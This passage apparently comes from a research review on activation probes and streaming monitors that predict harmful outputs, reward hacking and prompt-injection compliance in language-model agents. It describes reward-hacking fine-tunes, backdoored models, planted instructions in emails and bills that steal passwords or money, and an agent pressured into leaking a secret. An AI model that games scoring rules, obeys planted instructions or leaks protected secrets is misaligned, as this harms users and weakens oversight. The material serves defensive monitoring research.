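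Most of these probes did better than three language models that judged the reasoning as text, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. But the comparison favoured the probes, because the judges received only the reasoning, while the probes' input also included the user's request. A harder test used cases in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the original probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases.

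### When does the signal appear?

Predictions of maths errors were nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it, while predictions of harm improved gradually. When progress was measured in tokens, the order reversed. The harm signal stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while the maths signal was still improving at 4,000. This happened because the maths reasoning varied sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens could be most of one solution and a small part of another. An operator watching a live run doesn't know how long the reasoning will be, so they can't use "after 5%" as a rule for when to act. Chrabąszcz and colleagues analysed recorded runs and did not try to stop any.

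The model matters as well. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three small models on *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task properly, for example by stuffing in keywords that raise the score. They also trained ordinary versions of each model, and mixed versions in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training examples exploited the scoring rule.

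Their monitor first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier then scores each token. The researchers trained the classifier on the fully exploitative and ordinary versions, and tested it on the mixed ones too. They prompted the models to reason for about 64 to 512 tokens before answering.

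In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was strong early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it grew towards the end. In Falcon3 7B, it came late when 5% or 10% of the training examples were exploitative, and was spread more evenly when the share was higher. Changing the length of the reasoning did not alter these patterns. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning might therefore work on Llama but miss most of the signal in Qwen.

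These curves are averages over many prompts, so they do not give the lead time in any particular case. The classifier also learned to tell two versions of a model apart rather than to detect acts of cheating, so it might partly be responding to differences in style that the fine-tuning introduced. As a check, Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. When the fully exploitative versions answered without reasoning, F1 ranged from 0.78 for Qwen to 0.96 for Llama.

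The monitor's decision also comes later than its first signs of trouble, because it averages the token scores over the entire reasoning and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5. The alarm comes early enough to withhold the answer, but too late to interrupt the reasoning. When a model answers without reasoning, the average covers the whole answer, so an alarm comes only once the answer is complete. The researchers did not test any intervention.

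### Answers that form long before the reasoning ends

A model's final answer can sometimes be read almost from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which of four multiple-choice options DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) would eventually choose. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far.

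The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recalling a fact, the probe could often predict the answer from the beginning of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, its confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance even on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

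Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning and report when the reasoning indicated a final answer. On the easier questions, Gemini lagged far behind the probe. They take this gap as evidence that much of the written reasoning is "performative". But the text may still have contained clues to the answer, because they designed Gemini's instructions to discourage it from solving the question itself. A text reader allowed to solve the question might have matched many of the probe's early predictions.

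*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that in many reasoning runs, the model shifts abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. An early answer could itself be a warning sign. In *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), models given a hint often had their final answer ready at the start and then wrote reasoning to support it, while models without a hint usually remained uncertain until later.

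A familiar harmful request might resemble an easy question, where the decision can be read early, and a complicated plan might resemble a hard question. This is a conjecture, because these experiments did not test harmful actions.

### What happens when someone acts on the signal?

Boppana and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning once the probe was confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. According to the *Reasoning Theater* page from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, stopping at 95% confidence saved DeepSeek-R1 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues shortened reasoning by up to 55% in a similar way, with little effect on performance. These trials show that a program can act on an internal signal while the model is still reasoning, but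 their aim was to save compute, and a mistake led only to a wrong exam answer.

A system can use a signal from the end of the prompt to change what the model does next. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a system that does this before the model generates its first token. It reads a probe to decide whether the task needs a tool, then starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question."

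Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations directly. They subtracted the average activations before a decision not to call a tool from the average before a decision to call one. Adding the resulting vector v to the model's activations h pushes it towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. At the strongest settings, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated task flipped none, so the early signal appears to influence the decision as well as predict it. The model often changed its reasoning to justify the new decision. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only available tool controlled the volume. The unmodified model explained that it could not play music, but the modified one concluded that it should set the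 volume to 100. The written reasoning may therefore be less useful as evidence after this kind of intervention.

### How later events overturn a prediction

Boppana and colleagues give an example of reasoning that changes the answer. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which is correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to a difference between the two versions, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to another option. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

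Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate two quantities that a probe might estimate. The "commitment" is the chance that the answer would be correct if the model stopped now. The "verdict", Φ_t, is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. For monitoring, one can replace "correct" with "harmful". A probe trained on final outcomes estimates the verdict, and a perfect estimate would satisfy

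E[Φ_(t+1) | everything up to step t] = Φ_t

The forecast may change at the next step, but on average its next value equals its current one, because the forecast already includes any change that could be expected. Some predictions will therefore be wrong even if the probe is perfect. If it gives each of 100 runs a 90% chance of ending in harm, about 10 of them should end harmlessly.

To measure how often further reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer to a maths problem, and continued from each point four times. On average, 3.6% of continuations lost the correct answer, and at 348 of the points all four kept it. Late in the reasoning, changes from a wrong answer to a correct one were more common. Among runs still going between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points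 within the same runs.

They also inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points. The model was right only 32% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time if it continued, almost the same as without the false correction. A probe that tracked the current answer would have changed a lot, although the final outcome hardly did. Operators need a forecast of the final outcome if they are deciding whether to release the finished output, and the current answer if they plan to cut the reasoning short and use the answer the model has at that point.

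Misleading text can change a model's answer even when that answer was readable before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing the written reasoning changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the answer had usually formed without it. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with an incorrect version changed more than half of every model's answers.

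An agent receives new text each time it uses a tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and the third email contains planted instructions to forward the user's passwords. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the text so far, so they can't reveal the contents of an unopened email. If one inbox in 1,000 contains such an email and the agent obeys half the time, even a perfect forecast made then would normally put the risk at 0.05%. Once the model processes the email, the risk might rise to 50%, and a probe could detect the increase before the agent's next action.

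A monitor for agents therefore needs a new reading after each tool reply. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes ToolPulse, a system designed to catch unproductive tool use, which runs its checks on a suitable schedule. It checks each call after the agent proposes it but before it runs, then checks again after the tool replies but before the agent resumes reasoning. A probe on the same schedule would take a new reading when a tool returned an email, so a low score on the user's original request would not be enough to let the agent act on that email.

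## Can a signal stop an output while it is being written?

A probe that scores every token can react to a new request, a tool reply or a change in the reasoning almost as soon as it appears. But the probe can score a token only after the software has sampled it, so if the server sends each token immediately, the reader receives it before the probe has scored it.

### Hold each token, or accept an overrun

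One response is to send tokens immediately and cut the stream when a score crosses the threshold. The reader then sees the token that set off the alarm, plus whatever arrives before the stream stops. If the model writes r tokens a second, and scoring, deciding and stopping take d seconds in total, then

overrun ≈ r × d

If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the total delay is 0.1 seconds, the overrun is five tokens. In a tool call this usually does no harm, because the call can't run until it is complete. In a chat reply, five tokens are a few words, which hardly matter in the middle of long instructions but could reveal most of a password.

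The alternative is to hold each token until its score arrives, so the token that sets off the alarm never reaches the reader. This removes the overrun, but it does not help when the detector needs many tokens to recognize harmful text. If the score crosses the threshold 40 tokens into a harmful passage, the reader already has the first 39. An operator could instead hold back the latest 50 tokens, which would keep that whole passage off the screen. At 50 tokens a second, the reply would start a second later and then continue at normal speed.

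Alfano and colleagues measured the delay caused by holding each token until their probe has scored it. The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 0.0015% of what Beam needs. The delay was proportionally much larger, because each token has to wait for its score and the two programs compete for the processor. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's four processors, the median wait for the first token rose by a third, to 385 milliseconds, and the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second. The median time to finish a reply rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds, so an agent that needed 100 replies in a row would take almost a minute longer.

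Giving the probe a separate fifth processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6% and the time to finish a reply to 3.50 seconds. However, the operator has to pay for the extra processor, and throughput per processor falls.

### Training a probe to find the harmful passage

Alfano and colleagues work at Reflection AI, which makes Beam. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company released the model's weights in October 2026, so other companies that host Beam can read its activations too.

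The probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks and for the model giving that help. A single token is often poor evidence of either, since the same network scan can be part of a defence or an attack. The probe therefore compresses each token's 5,120 activations to 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. The update has the form

u_t = (1 − g_t) × u_(t−1) + g_t × c_t

where u is the memory, c_t is the new evidence from the current token, and g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old memory it replaces. Suppose one entry in the memory stands at 0.2. A suspicious token with c = 1 and g = 0.5 raises it to 0.6. If the next token is uninformative, with c = 0 and g = 0.1, the entry falls only to 0.54, so the probe still has most of the earlier evidence. A linear classifier then turns the memory into a score.

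The training labels are unusually fine-grained. A language model divided each conversation into "chunks", each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed set of questions about whether each chunk broke a cybersecurity policy. When an answer was uncertain, the model moved to more specific questions or followed both possibilities, and it labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. The conversations came from real use, outside vendors, and sessions in which an automated attacker tried to get AI agents to misbehave.

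During training, every token in a chunk has the chunk's label, but the highest-scoring tokens count most. This trains the probe to give at least one token a high score in each harmful chunk and every token a low score in each harmless one.

To find out whether the finer labels helped, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. In one matched pair, the probe with conversation labels was slightly better at recognising harmful conversations, with a partial AUROC of 0.958 against 0.947. (This version of the measure covers false-alarm rates up to 10%, and guessing still scores 0.5.) But it scored 0.614 at picking out harmful chunks in the model's own text, while the probe with chunk labels scored 0.863. An operator who wants to stop one command and let the model continue with harmless work needs the probe that is better at finding harmful chunks.

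### The probe against text classifiers

The main test used 6,282 new conversations to compare the probe with three language models that read the text, including Kimi K3. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about eight million times the probe's, although the probe also relies on everything Beam has computed. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

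| On the test conversations | Probe | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, all harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Recall, harmful user requests | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Recall, harmful help from the model | 92.4% | 67.5% |
| Recall, harmful conversations | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's lead is about 20 percentage points for chunks but only 1.5 for conversations. A conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags any part of it, so Kimi K3 could miss many harmful chunks and still catch nearly as many conversations. For deciding which accounts to investigate, the two monitors are almost equally good at this setting. The probe's advantage matters when the aim is to stop a particular output. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful conversations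 and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

The probe was trained on a million examples labelled by the same procedure as the test set, while Kimi K3 received only written instructions and had one call per chunk, with little reasoning. The probe may therefore have done better partly because it learned this particular labeller's criteria. A text classifier trained on the same chunks would have been a better comparison, but the study did not include one. Kimi K3 did have the advantage of reading each chunk to the end before scoring it.

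Some of Kimi K3's misses were also close. In the conversation about destroying billing records, it gave the destructive request 55 points out of 100, below its threshold of 63, and the passage with the command 50, below its threshold of 73.

The text classifiers did better than the probe on two other tests. On the set of isolated cybersecurity requests, 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless, all three had a higher partial AUROC. With the thresholds set for 1%, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, a much smaller model than Kimi K3, caught 62.2% and flagged only 0.27%.

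The other test used 3,217 harmless coding sessions. With the thresholds set for 5%, the probe raised false alarms in 18 sessions, while the three text classifiers raised them in 0, 1 and 3. The classifiers read whole sessions in this test, so in live use their verdicts would have come too late to stop anything during the session. An operator who only needs to find abusive sessions afterwards might still prefer them.

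An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe, which flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during the answer, and missed 87. This cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56% if an alarm during the answer counts as stopping the attack, or to 0.72% if only alarms before the answer count. In this test, scoring the answer token by token added very little to the earlier readings. The attacks were recorded without the probe in place, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who responds to it.

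### When did the first alarm come?

Of the 6,282 test conversations, 2,828 contained at least one harmful chunk. For these, Alfano and colleagues compared the first chunk that triggered the probe's alarm with the first chunk labelled harmful.

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 9.9% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56.1% |
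| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28.1% |
| Never | 168 | 5.9% |

The 94.1% recall for conversations counts the first three rows as equally good. In 66% of the conversations, the probe had raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk. In another 28.1%, it missed that chunk and raised its first alarm later.

An operator needs to know how often the alarm comes in time to prevent harm, and neither 66% nor 94% measures that. The first harmful chunk is sometimes a user's request, which does no damage by itself, so a "later" alarm, raised while the model is starting to comply, could still be early enough. But if the first harmful chunk ends with a command that deletes a database, an alarm in the next chunk is too late. The study does not separate these two kinds of late alarm. It also reports first-alarm times only for the probe, so we can't tell whether Kimi K3 would have been slower.

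Some of the 279 early alarms may be due to chance. In conversations that contained harm, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.80% in wholly harmless conversations. If the 21% rate also held before the harm began, a single earlier chunk per conversation would produce early alarms in 21% of conversations, more than twice the observed share. At the 0.80% rate, with independent errors, it would take 13 earlier chunks to reach the observed share of about 10%. The published rates imply that the harmful conversations had around 16 harmless chunks each on average, but they don't show how many came before the harm. The true rate before any harm appears is unknown, and many of the flagged chunks may have come after a harmful one, when the probe's memory still contained the evidence. Without a comparison with random alarms, like the one De Negri and colleagues made,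 the 279 alarms cannot be counted as successful predictions.

Labelling mistakes could also explain some of the early alarms. Many of the flagged chunks labelled harmless seemed to be harmful. If they were, the alarms only looked early because the labeller had placed the start of the harm too late in the output.

Alarms within the first harmful chunk have a different problem, because the chunk is labeled as a whole and the point where the harm begins isn't marked. Suppose a chunk has 150 tokens of reasoning followed by a 50-token tool call. Alarms at token 20 and token 199 both count as "within". At 50 tokens a second, the first comes 3.6 seconds before the call is complete and the second comes 0.02 seconds before. The first easily meets the timing condition, but the second probably fails it unless the host program holds the call.

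Alfano and colleagues had a good reason to put reasoning and action in the same chunk. If they had labelled only the command as harmful, an alarm during the reasoning that led to it would have counted as a false alarm, even though an operator would want that alarm. The chunks work well for training and for measuring recall, but measuring lead time would also require recording when each tool call ran or when each harmful sentence reached the user.

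### Three other streaming monitors

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) try to predict harmful outputs before they occur. Their detectors learn what a model's attention patterns and activations normally look like, then flag anything unusual. Developers therefore don't need examples of harm, which is useful if they can't anticipate what form it will take. They tested the detectors on two Llama models with a backdoor, which made the models produce harmful text when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

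The system caught essentially every triggered case when any one of its activation detectors could raise the alarm, but the AUROC was only 0.87 for one model and 0.66 for the other. A monitor that catches everything at some threshold has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − AUROC at that threshold, so the rates were at least 13% and 34% if the catch rate and AUROC describe the same combined score. Chaudhary and Barez don't report when during a response the alarms came, so the claim of advance prediction remains untested.

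Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, had only one label for each response. A probe trained to get the last token right can behave erratically on earlier tokens, which is a problem for any token-by-token monitor. Their probe has 20 million parameters and a memory similar to the one in Alfano and colleagues' probe. They trained it to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the response's label, with penalties for sudden jumps and for letting the danger score fall after it had risen.

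On WildGuard's harmful and harmless prompts, this training raised the probe's F1 from 0.51 to 0.83 when any single token could trigger a detection. Without the training, the probe had an F1 of 0.84 when Li and colleagues used only its prediction at the last token. The probe added about 0.4 milliseconds per token, which increased the time for a 1,024-token response by 1.9%.

Li and colleagues also trained text classifiers on the same data, a comparison missing from the Beam study. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that read the responses in ten-token pieces, reached an F1 of 0.89 on WildGuard, higher than the probe. On S-Eval, another set, the probe scored 0.92 and the best trained text classifier 0.88. Before this training, Llama Guard had scored only 0.56 and 0.45. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the power of their text-based alarms depended heavily on whether the underlying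 model had been trained to judge unfinished text, so beating an untrained text model is a fairly easy test for a probe.

In Li and colleagues' data, the first harmful word came within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of harmful responses, so there is usually some harmless text before it in which the probe could raise an alarm. They don't report how far before or after that word the alarms came. They report that the probe cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, but they calculated this by replacing each flagged response with a refusal, which a service can't do once it has streamed part of it to the user.

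The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) is trained to raise an alarm before the harm begins. Its main component learns from examples in which the first harmful token is marked, and the correct output at token t is 1 if

0 ≤ onset − t ≤ 16

At 50 tokens a second, 16 tokens last 0.32 seconds, enough for a program to react but not a person. A second component lowers the score when the reply looks supportive or cautious, and a third raises it when the activations drift in a direction typical of unsafe replies to the same prompt. The three together have only 387 trained parameters. To steady the result, the monitor averages over time:

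m_t = 0.3 × g_t + 0.7 × m_(t−1)

where g_t is the combined score at the current token. The averaging uses up some of the lead time. If g jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, m goes to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66, so a threshold of 0.6 delays the alarm by two tokens.

The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor raised an alarm on at most 10% of harmless examples in a separate dataset. They then gave two open models harmful requests and instructed them to answer directly and without refusing. On one set of 320 requests to Qwen3-8B, the monitor had raised an alarm in 57.5% of the answers by the eighth token and 64.4% by the 64th. It increased generation time by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text classifier designed for streaming.

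Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged only 10.6% of the same answers by the 64th token. But it used its built-in threshold, which the researchers did not adjust to give both monitors the same false-alarm rate. Every request in the test was also harmful, so the test did not measure how often either monitor would interrupt an ordinary user.

Nine-tenths of the monitor's alarms came within the first eight tokens, probably before most answers had become harmful. The monitor may have been predicting what the model was about to write, or it may have been reacting to the harmful request. In the second case, a text classifier given only the request could have stopped the same answers before their first token.

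## Does an early signal foretell the action or only describe the situation?

An early alarm may show that a model has met something dangerous without showing whether the model will act on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the bill contains a planted instruction to send $500 to a stranger. The agent might pay the bill and tell the user about the odd text on one run, but send the $500 on another. A probe that raised an alarm whenever the agent opened such a bill would stop the theft, but it would also stop the run in which the agent behaved well.

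Researchers call a planted instruction of this kind a prompt injection. They distinguish exposure, when the agent reads the instruction, from commitment, when it obeys it. The difference also matters for monitors that read only an agent's log because, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out, the planted text stays in the log even if the agent resists it.

An exposure alarm is a good reason to look more closely at a run. It can't replace a judge that decides whether a tool call should go ahead, because if an operator blocked every exposed run, anyone could halt the agent by sending it a malicious email.

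### Runs that read the attack and end safely

Exposure to a prompt injection is easy to detect. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that reached AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar attacks across eight models. These scores may overstate how well the probes detect attacks, since a probe can also learn features of the surrounding conversation, a problem described in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). One remedy is to compare the activations just before and just after the model reads the outside text, which keeps the conversation the same.

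In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha tested whether probes can also predict if an agent will obey a planted instruction. The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B, working on office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of 280 cases, 40 contained no attack. In the other 240, the agent read a planted instruction. It then called an unsafe tool in 141 of those cases and did not in the remaining 99. Each case had three steps, and the agent acted at the third, so Sinha tested prediction using only the probe's scores from the first two.

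Sinha first trained a probe to distinguish unsafe runs from all other runs. It scored all 99 runs in which the agent resisted an attack above all 40 clean runs, so its AUROC for detecting exposure to an attack was 1.000. Among the attacked runs, its AUROC for predicting the unsafe call was only 0.672. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the action, but it also flagged all 99 resisted runs and 18 of the clean ones. Looking only at the 141 early detections would therefore make the probe seem better at predicting unsafe actions than it was.

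Sinha then trained a probe on attacked runs alone, so that the presence of an attack could no longer help, and the AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.853. Only about half of that rise came from the new training examples, which brought the AUROC to 0.763 with the original type of probe, which compares a run's activations with the average for each class. The rest came from switching to a linear probe with learned weights.

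A simple text classifier that weighs words and word pairs, trained on the same attacked runs, scored 0.855, so the text the agent had read predicted its next action as well as its activations did. When Sinha kept all the cases with the same user task on one side of the train-test split, the probe's score fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780. The last two columns of the table use this stricter split, and the table also includes two other models.

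| AUROC | Exposure, first probe | Obedience, first probe | Obedience, probe trained on attacked runs | Obedience, text classifier trained on attacked runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The first probe learned different things in the three models, even though the training recipe was the same. On Mistral, it usually scored clean runs above resisted attacks, so it was worse than guessing at detecting exposure. Most of the "safe" training examples for Mistral (313 of 353) were resisted attacks, so the probe had mainly learned to tell obedience from resistance. An operator can't know from the recipe whether a probe has learned to detect exposure or obedience, and has to test for each separately.

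The better probe would still be hard to use, because catching 90% of the unsafe Qwen runs meant also flagging 34% of the resisted attacks. The text classifier had to flag 39%. When the attacks used different wording, the linear probe's AUROC dropped to 0.572, compared with 0.794 for the text classifier and 0.756 for the cruder averaging probe. On travel tasks, the averaging probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.717 for the text classifier, but only 15 of those runs were unsafe.

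Language models that judge text can also mistake exposure to an attack for a commitment to comply with it. Sinha asked Qwen to rate the chance that its context contained an attack and the chance that it would comply. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.985 for detecting the attack and 0.615 for predicting its own behaviour. Sinha did not test a stronger judge, which might have done better.

One reason exposure to an attack is easier to detect than compliance may be that the two arise in different parts of the network. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and sent it requests to abandon that role. Probes could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 hardly ever changed whether the model complied.

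### Once the call is visible

Sinha also tested a tool policy, a rule that looks up the proposed tool in a list of unsafe ones. Once the agent had written its call, this rule had an AUROC of 1.000, so reading the activations could not improve on it. Sinha concludes that a probe is worth using only if it predicts the unsafe call before the agent writes it.

The rule scores perfectly because Sinha defined an unsafe run by the name of the tool. If the user had asked for a payment and the planted instruction changed only the recipient, the tool's name would be correct, and the operator would need a judge that understood the request. The experiment did not cover such cases, but the argument for lead time still holds because the completed call also includes the recipient.

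The probe provided lead time, with an AUROC of 0.878 two steps before the action, the earliest point available, and 0.871 one step before. That would normally leave plenty of time to stop the call. But the text classifier could give its warning at the same two points, so an operator could have had the same lead time without reading any activations.

### Is the outcome settled when the agent reads the attack?

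Sinha's agent always chose its most likely next token, so each case had only one possible ending. Most agents sample their tokens, so the same bill can lead to payment on one run and theft on another. To measure how often this happens, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs until the agent had just read the attack, then let it continue four or eight times from the same state.

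They summarised the results as the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed at that moment:

V = variance of p(s) / [p̄ × (1 − p̄)]

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from state s, and p̄ is the average over all states. Suppose there are four states, and the agent always obeys from the first, never from the second, and half the time from the other two. The average is 0.5, the variance is 0.125, and V is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. V would be 1 if the outcome were certain from every state, and 0 if the chance were the same from every state. If V were 0, the operator could not use anything read at that moment to predict which runs would go wrong.

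For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning. With reasoning, it fell to 0.62, and the share of states with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. As with readings at the end of a prompt, a probe can't tell apart runs that continue from the same state. V also depends on the model, and was only 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning.

An ordinary AUROC doesn't show this limit. Most of the pairs it compares come from different states, so a monitor can score well by recognising which bills are dangerous. Jia and colleagues therefore also compared obedient and resistant runs from the same state. After 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o had an ordinary AUROC of 0.58 but only 0.52 on these matched pairs, so it hardly predicted which runs from the same state would resist.

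Probes on activations did not predict the decision earlier than text classifiers did. In the first 20% of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC on matched pairs ranged from 0.07 below to 0.03 above that of a text classifier trained on the same runs, and no difference was statistically significant. When the agent had just read the attack, probes and text classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 on unfamiliar tasks. Perfect knowledge of each state's risk would have given 0.83 to 0.99, so both kinds of monitor missed much of what was already determined at that point.

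Because the endings are random, studies that run each case once will record some unlikely outcomes as labels, and these labels lower the score of even a perfect probe. Among the reasoning agents, up to 21% of the labels in a setting were of this kind.

### A warning just before the act

In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one AI agent spends up to 20 rounds pressing another to reveal a secret, such as a password for releasing software. The second agent has orders never to share it, but often gives in after refusing several times. Raghav compared each call that leaked the secret only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the pressure.

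The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent wrote anything. On scenarios held out of its training, it used Qwen3-32B's activations to predict whether the next call would leak, with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC fell to 0.75 one call earlier, and was 0.53 for predicting whether the run would ever end in a leak. The signal foretells the action, but only just before it happens. That is early enough for a program to stop the call, but too late for anyone who wants to follow the argument as it develops and step in a few rounds ahead.

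Most of the probe's apparent advantage over a commercial text monitor came from its training. The monitor, which had no training on these leaks, scored 0.76 on the same calls, but a classifier that only counts words, trained on the same labels as the probe, scored 0.93. On a separate set of test runs, the probe scored 0.98 and the text classifier 0.96, a difference within the margin of error.

The probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls in the test runs when its threshold was set to flag 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret. It flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent was asked for the secret but never leaked it. Those runs were long, and 59% of them contained at least one false alarm, so an operator could not use that threshold to shut the agent down.

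Raghav also checked whether the probe responded to the broken rule or only to the disclosure. In new runs, the agent sometimes had permission to share the value. When the agent shared the value right after reading it, the probe flagged between 97% and 100% of the disclosures, whether permitted or forbidden. Among other disclosures, the probe flagged 61% of the forbidden ones and 33% of the permitted ones. Pressure from another agent may explain this gap, since it preceded only the forbidden ones. A probe can thus predict what an agent is about to do without distinguishing permitted actions from forbidden ones. A judge that has read the operator's rule has a clear advantage in making that distinction.

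### Recognising harm or planning to refuse

A monitor for a chat model often has to handle users who ask for something harmful. The model may refuse these requests itself, so a probe adds protection only if it catches the ones the model would have answered.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this question on 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. A monitor's score might reflect a judgment that the request is harmful or the model's plan to refuse it, and they distinguish the two. They read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, after a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Their main example is Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests.

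To separate judgment from plan, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. If both models' scores only judged the request, they would rank these requests in the same way, and a ranking that matched one model's refusals would be wrong about the other's. The test adds up how well each score predicts its own model's refusals:

Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

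If both models share a ranking that scores 0.8 for A, it must score 0.2 for B, so Π is 0. Π is above 0 when each model's score follows that model's own decision. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal. Latent Guard's signal therefore mostly describes the request at the first position and predicts what the model will do at the second.

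The researchers then tried the monitors on reworded requests. Some harmful ones used slang or a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones used alarming words. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones, fewer than the model's own refusals. Just before the reply it caught 44%. (These are medians over 15 models. The median gain over a model's own refusals was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points.)

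Despite that gain, the detailed results suggest that the activations don't reveal more than the model's behaviour does. Just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and only 18% of those it answered. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, so many of the "answers" were harmless. In a check of 135 "answers" to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. The others were mostly partial or cleaned-up replies, or refusals in different words.

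An operator wants an alarm when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, but this score is highest when the model is about to refuse one. A justification that gets the model to comply will usually also lower the score. In one example, Gemma 3 12B accepted a request about fabricating invoices because the user said it was for fraud prevention, and Latent Guard missed it at both positions.

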